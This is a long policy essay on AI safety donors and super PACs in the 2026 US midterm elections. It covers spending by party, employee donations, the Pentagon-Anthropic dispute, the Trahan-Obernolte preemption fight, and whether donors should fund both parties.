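The first large test was in Texas in March. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by the middle of that month, Leading the Future's Republican arm had accounted for more than three-quarters of AI groups' spending on congressional races there. The network had promised to support both parties, but in Texas it had spent only on Republicans. Public First used both of its party arms in the state. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out that early wins in Texas and North Carolina helped Leading the Future look powerful, especially to people who didn't follow politics in those states closely.

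Ricketts is a questionable choice for AI safety donors because his concern about AGI seems to be that the United States will lose a race to China. That could make him an ally on keeping advanced chips from China, which Anthropic also wants, but not necessarily on testing American models. Supporting him may still have been worthwhile if it gave the network access to a senator who would otherwise have listened mainly to the industry. The network spent $263,000 on him, about 2 percent of what it spent on Bores.

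Hern's loyalties are even less certain. Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent about $253,000 on him on a single day in July, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. The two networks want different laws, so Hern can't fully satisfy both. One of them may have misjudged him, or both may have wanted access to a likely senator. The $808,000 that Public First spent on Hern counts as Republican money in the party split, but it may not have added a Republican vote for safeguards.

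Marsha Blackburn, whose bills Public First promoted in its first ad, had a stronger record on regulation. But she was running for governor, and federal filings don't cover state races. Ads that promote a politician's bills without asking people to vote for them can also fall outside campaign spending totals. The party split may therefore understate how much the network helped some Republicans.

Some Republicans in state politics also have a clear interest in AI safety. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia won a contest for the Utah state Senate in June after months of public defiance over AI safety. Donors who look only at congressional races will miss people like him, who may later run for higher office.

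### Donations from AI company employees

Hard money, given directly to campaigns, was more partisan. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists donations from the company's employees to a set of groups and candidates involved in AI politics. All seven candidates listed are Democrats, and together they received about $780,000.

Bores received $263,000, Scott Wiener $202,000 and Rutinel $192,000, together 84 percent of the total. The other four recipients were Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who both ran for the Senate in Michigan, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and Colin Allred of Texas. Leaving out New York's 12th District does not change the split here, because the remaining $517,000 also went entirely to Democrats.

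The list is incomplete, however. Transformer had earlier counted more than $880,000 in campaign donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, more than the seven candidates received in total. One employee had given over $146,000. The legal maximum is $7,000 per candidate, or $49,000 for all seven, so this employee must have given to others as well. Some of the unlisted money may have gone to Republicans.

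Employees of other AI companies also supported Bores and Wiener. Mission Local found that 16 people at OpenAI gave Bores $86,000, even though the company's president was helping to fund the campaign against him. Seventeen OpenAI employees gave Wiener $93,000, and four Google DeepMind employees gave him about $19,000.

The three leading recipients had each helped write a major state AI law. An employee who judged candidates by their record on AI, regardless of party, could easily have chosen the same three. But many technology workers also agree with Democrats on other issues, which would make supporting them easier. The donations alone can't show which reason mattered more.

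Employees' gifts to the super PACs' party arms were almost evenly split, with $105,000 going to Defending Our Values and $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy, nearly all of it from Leike. They gave much more to the super PAC that can support either party. So at least some of these donors were willing to help Republicans if someone else picked the candidates.

Anthropic employees had also given about $360,000 to AnthroPAC, the company's political action committee, which Transformer expected to support both parties. Even if AnthroPAC gave all of it to Republicans, Democrats would still have about two-thirds of the combined hard money.

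These contributions are small next to the super PACs' budgets. The $780,000 given to the seven Democrats is about 3 percent of what Public First spent for and against candidates. But hard money is the easiest AI safety money to trace to one party, because campaigns disclose their donors.

### November's results

In the closest races, most Republicans with help from either network lost in November, according to the Fortune tally that Stan reports. White's review, published the morning after the election, shows the same pattern in competitive races where AI groups had spent money and news organizations had called a winner.

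| Race | Candidate AI groups helped | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against Evans; You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Don Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
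| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
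| Iowa, Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | AI groups, $81,000 | Lost |

Both Democrats won, but only one of the eight Republicans did. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though one of the Republicans it backed lost. The candidates' positions on AI probably explain little of this. Democrats also flipped seats where AI groups spent nothing, and Hashim thinks AI didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

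Anger about data centers may have influenced results in a few places. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham lost despite the largest sum either AI network spent on a competitive general election race. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also concludes that opposition to data centers helped Democrats and that groups favoring rapid AI development struggled to turn money into victories. These effects are hard to separate from the wider swing against Republicans.

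Overall win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 primaries by July, according to CNBC, and most of its general election money went to safe seats. Public First's candidates won two of the competitive races above and lost one, which is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

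The results affected which Republicans the network can work with in the new Congress. Alabama had redrawn Marques's district to favor Republicans, so whoever won the primary looked likely to win the seat, but Marques lost. Public First had spent more than three times as much on Marques as on Ricketts, the only Republican in the table who won.

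## Has the money tied AI safety to the Democrats so far?

There is little evidence that it has. Trump and his allies have called Anthropic left-wing, and some have pointed to its Democratic donors, but they began doing so before the Public First network ran its first ad in February 2026. Nobody has shown that safety money turned Republican politicians against safeguards, and a few Republicans moved toward safeguards while groups were spending it.

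The worry about money depends on four claims: safety money concentrates on one party, people come to associate the cause with that party, the other party's politicians move away from it, and their voters follow. The first claim is only partly true of 2026. Most of Public First's campaign spending helped Democrats, but only because of one Manhattan primary. The network also launched a campaign to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, with a budget about as large as what Public First spent on Alex Bores, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

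Some smaller groups are easier to label as Democratic. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). A Republican could cite that group as an example of partisan safety money.

### Attacks on Anthropic's donors

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, published around September 2025, counted donations from the company's chief executive, board members and investors over several elections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $214,000, about 0.12% of the total. The article itemizes only about $64 million, and two people gave $58 million of that. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, gave $38 million, and Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, gave more than $20 million before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025.

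Little of this looks like AI safety money. Moskovitz's $38 million and $7 million from Hastings went to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris for president. According to the article, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave $5.6 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. The law caps donations to a campaign, so nearly all of that must have gone to other groups. Bankman-Fried gave it before he invested in Anthropic.

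The article is better evidence of how critics were attacking Anthropic. An anonymous former Trump official called the company a "safe haven for Biden officials" and claimed that people in Washington often saw its product as "woke AI". The official objected to Anthropic's staff, policies and links to effective altruism, as well as its backers' donations. Two former Biden officials did hold senior jobs there, and Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Critics would have had plenty of other reasons to attack the company even if every investor had stopped giving to Democrats.

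David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made similar charges in October 2025, after Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark published a talk about how powerful and dangerous AI could become. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would favor it over smaller rivals. When Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic, Sacks called him the "leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and added, "All we needed to know." Sacks also claimed that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

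Sacks was clearly using a donor's party as a reason to distrust the company, though Hoffman was known for funding Democrats, not AI safety. Amodei replied that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. He noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan and had backed California's SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers. He also cited studies finding that its models weren't unusually biased. His reply answered the charges about small companies and "woke" models, but it couldn't undo the donations already made to Democrats.

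Donations alone don't seem to have decided how the Trump administration treated AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $200,000 toward Biden's 2024 campaign, nearly as much as Amodei gave to Democrats in total, and had once compared Trump to Hitler. But Altman later praised Trump, and OpenAI stayed on good terms with the White House. In August 2025 the administration approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers to federal agencies, although Anthropic's backers had made most of their known donations by then. Officials probably cared more that Anthropic opposed their policies, notably the moratorium on state AI laws.

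### The Pentagon dispute

The administration broke with Anthropic in February 2026 over how the military could use the company's AI. Anthropic objected to its use in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such uses but still insisted on access without limits, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede". The next day, February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from working with it, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

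Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", but his stated complaint was about its contract. In the post that Fox News published, he accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Anthropic had given Public First Action its first $20 million the same month. That gift may have made officials less willing to compromise, but the disagreement over surveillance and weapons would have existed without it.

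The dispute could still affect how Republicans see safety money. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network, so Republicans the network supports now risk being associated with a company that Trump has called "radical left". Even so, Republican voters nominated Pete Ricketts in Nebraska and Rhett Marques in Alabama, both of whom the network supported.

A few weeks after Trump's attack, his administration became more worried about AI risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Administration officials who had dismissed AI's dangers to national security began to consider mandatory licensing of advanced models. Trump signed an order to set up voluntary government testing of models before their release. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar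 foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

Commentators disagreed about the administration's motives for the June order, and hostility toward Anthropic may have been one of them. But officials probably would not have considered licensing if they had rejected AI safety as a Democratic cause. They apparently gave more weight to evidence of what a new model could do than to the politics of the company that built it. By September, though, Trump was calling the danger a hoax. The White House had moved toward safeguards and then away from them within about five months. Safety groups kept raising money throughout, so it is hard to see how the money could explain both changes.

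### Candidates who avoid AI

AI money has made some politicians keep quiet, but the best evidence is about Democrats who feared the industry's money. In spring 2026, the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reported that party consultants had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups, which had amassed more than $300 million. People close to four campaigns confirmed this. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative said candidates saw little benefit in risking $20 million of hostile spending, so "it is going to be easier to say nothing". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, thought corporate money had a chilling effect on both parties.

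Leicht thinks any political spending on AI can scare politicians away from the subject, but he blames "high-profile industry spending" for the candidates he describes who had stopped commenting on AI. Neither Leicht nor the Financial Times names a Republican who gave up on AI safety because safety donors had helped Democrats.

Silence also differs from the outcome that safety donors fear most. A Republican who has said nothing about AI can vote for a testing law without reversing a public position, unlike one who has denounced AI safety as a Democratic scare.

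Democrats didn't stay silent for long. The Financial Times found that only a handful of Democrats besides Bores had put AI at the center of their campaigns, including Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Scott Wiener in California. But by November, the Democrats who won competitive Senate races had all called for curbs on the industry. According to the Financial Times, many Democrats had said in the spring that the attacks on Bores only raised his profile, which may have made candidates less afraid of the industry's money. They may also just have noticed how unpopular the industry was.

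The national party moved more slowly. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized Democrats in August for still not setting out a vision for AI. AI safety could hardly have become part of the party's identity by then if the party had no agreed position.

Some Republicans did the opposite of what the chain predicts. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he responded by campaigning against money from AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. He won his race. In Florida, Leading the Future helped fund a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor. By August, Donalds had announced federal legislation to regulate data centers and signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. These are only two cases, and Donalds was responding partly to anger about data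 centers, but neither man seems to have treated AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

Voters have had little chance to connect safety money with a party. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) found in June that both networks had mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads. The main exception was the Manhattan primary, where, according to KERA News (2026), an early ad attacked Bores by arguing that laws like New York's RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Few Republican voters had reason to follow a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Most Republicans still wanted stricter AI regulation in October, and no published poll seems to have measured their views of the donors.

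### The ads against Lori Trahan

In June 2026 a leading AI safety group attacked Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, over the Great American AI Act, a bill she was writing with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They released a draft on June 4 with two more members from each party.

The draft would have required AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. It defined these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would also have had to report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen the auditors,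 and its funding would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how companies and individuals use AI, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the new federal rules.

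Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began running ads against the plan that Monday, three days before the draft came out. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also runs the Public First network's Democratic super PAC. One ad showed 1960s civil rights demonstrations, warned that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back those rights, and claimed that Trahan was siding with them. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting. *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* put the cost in the six figures and called the ads "character assassination".

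ARI seriously objected to the draft. Carson argued that it would turn federal protections from a "floor" that states could add to into a "ceiling," just as AI was changing quickly. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Carson saw the states as a backstop because Congress had repeatedly failed to act. Carson conceded in The Boston Globe that the draft would leave many state laws alone, but he didn't think those laws were enough.

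Trahan replied that her draft applied the toughest state laws to the whole country. She said she had given states a part in enforcement because people feared that the Trump administration wouldn't enforce the rules. In *Congress must act now on AI*, she also argued that lawmakers shouldn't wait for "a more opportune moment" while workers' jobs were at risk.

Bullock partly agreed with both. He called the draft the best federal plan for AI safety introduced so far, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. Courts would probably block any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they develop their models. That might include some laws protecting children from chatbots, along with stronger laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. Bullock expected most of the AI safety community to support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it overrode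 only the state laws it replaced.

Bullock's analysis supports ARI's position on preemption. But the ads left out the draft's safety rules, and Leicht thinks politicians will remember this. He suspects that the campaign scared away some potential co-sponsors and that legislators with new ideas about AI safety now expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". Keller noted that Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election, so the ads may have served mainly to warn anyone willing to work with Republicans.

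Leicht still considers ARI's strategy reasonable. The group expected a better deal later, and it had allies such as unions and child safety groups that would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. He also thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway.

The episode points to a danger that the chain leaves out, which is that safety money could make AI more partisan by discouraging Democrats from compromising, even if it has no effect on Republicans. Carson used a party cue for this purpose when he warned that technology companies and the Trump administration "would love to see a Democrat push forward their plan" (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). The coalition that wrote to Trahan in May also named the administration among its opponents, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). Messages like these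 may persuade Democrats in Massachusetts, but people also learn from them that preemption is Trump's idea and that Democrats should oppose it.

However, opposition to preemption came from both parties. The 203 state legislators who signed a letter against it included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) shows that a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led that effort with ARI. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

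Three co-chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy also rejected the draft the day it came out, in the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Public First and Leading the Future had both supported co-chairs of the commission, so campaign money doesn't readily explain their decision.

The sponsors kept working together after the ads. On July 23 the same three Democrats and three Republicans introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, credited outside experts and advocates with helping to improve it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended it, saying, "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites".

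In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the changes to the bill but objected that it would override state laws immediately and permanently, while its system of independent audits would take years to build. ARI's pressure may therefore have helped produce a better bill, though nobody knows how many Republicans or Democrats would have backed an earlier version if the ads hadn't run.

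### Other reasons the parties might divide

Four other developments could have linked AI safety to Democrats. The table compares their timing with Public First's first ad in February 2026.

| Possible cause | Timing | Would it have divided the parties without safety money? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's alliance with AI companies | About a year before the ad | Probably |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | The same month | Probably, at least in their views of Anthropic |
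| Anger over data centers | Already an issue by January 2026 | Partly, but it also divides Republicans from one another |
| The national swing to Democrats | November 2026, after most of the spending | It changed who controls Congress more than what either party wants |

Trump's alliance with the industry is the most convincing of these explanations, partly because it came well before the safety groups' ads. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that by January 2026, some Democrats wanted to respond to his embrace of AI by challenging technology billionaires and defending workers, while others preferred a friendlier approach to the industry.

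Donors on the industry's side may have contributed to this division. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* lists several major Trump donors among Leading the Future's backers, including Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Democrats who saw Trump's donors paying for a campaign against AI rules would have had a reason to support those rules even if safety donors had spent nothing.

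Data centers explain some of the Democrats' interest in AI, too. Axios wrote in August that few voters cared much about AI apart from the link between data centers and electricity bills. But data centers also became an issue in a Republican House primary in Utah, so local anger about them doesn't always help Democrats. Safety groups did not create that anger, and a Democrat who campaigned against data centers may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

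The national swing will probably make AI safety look more Democratic from January. Democrats will chair the committees and write most of the bills, including any that many Republicans support. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would replace Trahan's compromise with the party's own plan, which would concede less to the industry on preemption. Since Democrats won seats where AI groups spent nothing, most of this change would have happened without the money.

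### Comparisons that could show an effect

The most direct test would compare Republicans whose Democratic opponents received safety money with similar Republicans whose opponents did not. If the money pushes Republicans away, the first group should become more hostile to AI safeguards. But the known spending in competitive general elections includes only two clear cases, Gabe Evans in Colorado and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both lost, so neither will vote on AI bills in the new Congress.

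Votes in 2027 could show whether Republicans who got help from safety groups act differently from other Republicans, but the sample would be small. If ten such Republicans voted on a testing bill and six supported it, the margin of error on that 60 percent would be about 30 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.30). Public First also used a questionnaire to look for sympathetic candidates, so those it helped may already have been friendlier to safeguards. Researchers would need to compare them with Republicans who had made similar statements about AI before the spending began.

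Researchers could learn more by scoring what every Republican in Congress said about AI each month. If new AI capabilities influence Republicans most, they should have become more supportive of safeguards after the announcement of Mythos in April. If they were reacting to safety money, they should have become more hostile around June, when the Manhattan race drew national attention. A change that began only after September 14 would suggest that Trump's hoax post caused it.

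The Manhattan race might also help show how voters reacted. If Bores's supporters advertised on New York television stations, Republicans in suburban New Jersey and Long Island would have seen ads for a candidate they couldn't vote for. Pollsters who asked suburban Republicans about AI before and after June could compare those around New York with those around Boston or Philadelphia.

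## Should AI safety donors fund both parties, and how?

Neither party has fully committed to a position on AI risk, so donors can still choose whether to fund both. The better choice depends largely on how Congress is likely to pass a safety law. Members of both parties could vote for it together, or one party could pass it alone once it controls the House, the Senate and the presidency.

### Reasons to fund both

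Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so even 56 Democratic senators would need four Republicans to pass a law on testing AI models. Winning over the fourth Republican could decide whether the bill passes, but a donation that only makes a Democratic supporter keener on the bill changes nothing. Leicht adds that everyone who votes for such a bill has to be able to explain it to their own constituents. Somebody therefore has to work out a case for AI safety that suits conservatives as well as one that suits progressives.

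Control of the government also changes often. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2025 and 2026, but Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027. A donor who had backed only Republicans in 2025 would now have few allies among the new committee chairs, and backing only Democrats today could cause the same problem in a few years.

A friendly president doesn't solve this, because the next one can undo any executive order, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Presidents have also made AI policy without Congress. In June 2026, for instance, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. Leicht therefore wants donors to help candidates from both parties work out what to say about AI safety before the 2028 presidential primaries.

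Donors who start by funding both parties can also switch to funding one later. Switching from one party to both is much harder, because once voters associate a cause with one party, a politician from the other party who takes it up risks losing a primary.

### Reasons to rely on one party

The Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022 with no Republican votes. If climate campaigners had insisted on Republican support, they would probably have had to settle for something like the 2020 energy research law, which didn't require any industry to give anything up.

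The 2022 law came 13 years after the House passed the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which died in the Senate. During those years Democrats lost the House, the Senate and the presidency, but their voters and allied groups still expected them to act on climate when they regained power. If neither party has promised its voters anything on an issue, politicians can drop it after a defeat.

The comparison with AI has a weakness, though. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to measures that mainly affect taxes and spending. Unlike clean energy subsidies, a requirement that companies test their models probably wouldn't qualify, so it would need 60 Senate votes. A Senate majority could change the 60-vote rule, but when Democratic leaders tried to do so for a voting rights bill in January 2022, two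 of their own senators refused. So a party might control the presidency and both houses of Congress and still be unable to pass an AI safety law alone.

Democrats have already made promises on AI that would be awkward to break. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats used "tech accountability" in paid advertising, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such ads from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, warned that returning to light regulation and Silicon Valley fundraisers would make the party's base resentful and lose it votes in 2028. But most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and a Democrat could keep those promises without addressing catastrophic risk. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash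 needs a plan*, thinks the election gave Democrats a mandate to rein in AI companies, but questions whether they can avoid repeating their mistakes from the social media era.

Leicht reports a blunter version of the one-party argument, although he disagrees with it. On this view, Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and no Democrat can win against the combined opposition of unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion, so safety donors should join the coalition that Democrats already have. Donors who dislike that coalition would, on the same view, do better to fund another cause, such as mosquito nets.

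Some people in that coalition also think trying to please both parties would weaken the law. themayadecline (2026), a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, sees AI safety as a fight against corporate power. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will be a reliable ally. The adviser expects the fight to last for decades and thinks the populist left knows how to win it. If that is right, a movement used to fighting companies may be more useful than a few friendly Republicans. But conservatives can distrust corporate power too, so the argument supports populism more than the Democrats.

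Democrats don't need Republican votes to pass laws in California, New York or Illinois, which have the best-known laws on advanced AI. That is another reason for donors to rely on one party. But in 2025, Democrats needed Republican votes in the US Senate to stop Congress from overriding laws like these.

Republicans might also follow the Democrats on AI safety. garrison argues that partisan pressure works when the public agrees with it, and that Trump is most likely to move on AI if people with large audiences, many of them partisan, keep talking about it. But garrison also favors funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, for much the same reasons, so someone who doesn't fear polarization can still want to fund both sides.

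The 2026 results appear to favor groups that picked a side, but a strong year for Democrats may explain this. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both want Democrats to own the issue. Gage lists ten candidates whom at least one of them opposed in the general election, and all ten lost. Most of those candidates were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also say in *AISN #85* that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

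### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that if AI safety stays bipartisan, there is a 25 percent chance that any given two-year Congress will pass a safety law. If it becomes one party's issue, the chance is 50 percent when that party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, and 2 percent otherwise. If the party has full control a quarter of the time, the average chance is:

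0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 2% = 14%

The bipartisan route is better on these numbers. To match it, the party would have to pass a law 94 percent of the time when it had full control. But if the bipartisan route had only a 10 percent chance of working, the party would need to succeed 34 percent of the time.

A lot depends on how likely a bipartisan law is. Congress passed no major AI safety law between 2023 and the 2026 midterms, but that is only weak evidence that 25 percent is too high, because the period covers just two Congresses. If each had a 25 percent chance of passing a law, both would fail to pass one 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

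How often the party has full control also matters. Democrats have had it in three of the 17 Congresses since 1993, or about 18 percent. Using that figure lowers the one-party chance from 14 to about 10 percent. For that chance to reach 25 percent with the other numbers unchanged, the party would need full control nearly half the time.

The example treats all laws as equally good, but a party that doesn't have to compromise can write a stronger one. If the one-party law did twice as much good, a 14 percent chance of it would be worth slightly more than a 25 percent chance of the bipartisan law. But if the risk of repeal by the other party cut the one-party law's expected benefit in half, the one-party route would again be worth only about half as much as the bipartisan one.

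Urgency matters even more, because the 14 percent is an average over many Congresses. Trump will be president until January 2029, and until then Democrats can't pass a law without his support or that of many Republicans. In the example, the one-party chance for the next two years is therefore 2 percent. A donor who expects dangerous AI systems by 2028 has a strong reason to seek Republican votes now, while one who expects them in the late 2030s can wait for a friendlier government.

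A donor with $10 million can only slightly raise the chance that any one route to a law succeeds, so it matters how much the money would raise each chance, not just how high each one is already. Helping an eleventh Democrat who agrees with the first ten may do less than helping the first Republican who agrees with them, even if Democrats are more likely to pass a law.

### Ways to spend across parties

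The table compares eight ways to help both parties, several of which a donor could combine.

| Approach | Main cost | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sums for each party | Weak candidates get money to keep the totals even | Politicians take the money and ignore the issue |
| Equal numbers of candidates | Good candidates in one party go without help | One expensive race makes the totals lopsided anyway |
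| Separate arms for each party | Two staffs, whose ads may contradict each other | Reporters trace both arms to the same donors |
| Independent groups led by conservatives | Donors give up control over tactics | Critics call the group a front, or it drifts to other goals |
| Many small organizations | Duplicated staff and public disagreements | Inexperienced or dishonest operators waste the money |
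| Primaries in safe seats | Opponents may match the spending | The candidate loses, or would have won anyway |
| A single issue | Fewer allies | Opponents link the group to other causes regardless |
| Education instead of elections | No direct reward for helpful politicians | People agree but vote on something else |

Giving both parties equal sums is the simplest approach to explain, but one big race can make it very expensive. The Public First network would have needed to spend nearly $9 million more on Republicans to match what it spent helping Democrats in 2026, including Alex Bores. That is more than it spent on all its Republican candidates combined.

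A donor who wanted to fund equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would have trouble finding enough Republicans. Roe's list of members of Congress who were clearly or mostly worried about AI safety had eight Democrats and only two Republicans, so the donor would have to ignore six of the Democrats or add Republicans who mainly care about something else, such as competition with China. It may be better to apply the same published test to every candidate and accept the split that results. The donor could then point to the test when critics complain about the split, though Republicans who saw only the totals might not be persuaded.

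Industry groups often donate to both sides for a different reason, which is to get a hearing more than to win a vote. Astral Codex Ten says the average PAC donates to incumbents who will obviously win and to both candidates in close races. Its hypothetical example is a member of Congress who has to vote on a toilet regulation bill and notices that a toilet industry group gave $3,295 to the last campaign. The member takes that group's call first and listens to it longest, even if the group also gave to the opponent. This approach could suit safety donors when a politician has no firm view on AI, but it makes little sense when one candidate is clearly better on the issue.

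Separate party arms help a group appeal to Republicans, but they also encourage it to support someone in each party, whatever the quality of the candidates. This can annoy people in both parties. In a comment on Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused Public First of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also complained that the network had alienated possible allies on the left by spending in contentious Democratic primaries.

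An organization that conservatives run themselves should be more credible to other conservatives than the Republican arm of a larger network. In 2024, well before Public First existed, VentureBeat reported on a similar effort, a new AI safety super PAC cofounded by Mark Beall and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had been active in the early Tea Party movement. The group called itself bipartisan and planned a national campaign to educate voters about AI. Beall said it had secured initial investments and planned to raise millions of dollars more.

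Donors to such a group have to let it disagree with them. Leicht writes that good political operatives may accept some guidance on policy but won't let funders control their tactics. A conservative group might, for example, support a testing law but also want to override state laws, a move many safety donors oppose. If the donors forbade the group from taking that position, critics could fairly call it a front.

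### One large network or many small groups

Leicht proposes "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". Employees of AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers go public, and he expects many of them to spend money on politics. They can now choose among only a few safety organizations, most of which share the same allies and tactics. Leicht wants donors to build many separate groups before the money arrives, including some that disagree with one another.

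Part of his argument is that donors disagree about policy. Some want AI companies to keep their best models internal, while others think releasing models gradually is the only safe way to learn about them. Some want the government to nationalize the companies. A single network can't represent all of them, so some of its donors will be paying for policies they don't want.

Candidates also disagree about whom they would work with. Leicht expects that an unconventional Republican might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the technology industry might accept narrow rules for the most advanced models but avoid the usual groups that favor regulation. A left-wing populist might want to talk about catastrophic risk but refuse to deal with anyone connected to an AI company. Each would need a different group to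 work with.

Leicht also thinks a large network attracts opposition. When two rival networks dominate, each has a reason to attack the candidates the other supports, as happened to Bores. A small amount of hostile spending can turn a candidate's support from safety donors into a scandal, so a rival doesn't need to match every dollar. That kind of campaign would be harder to run against many groups with different leaders and politics.

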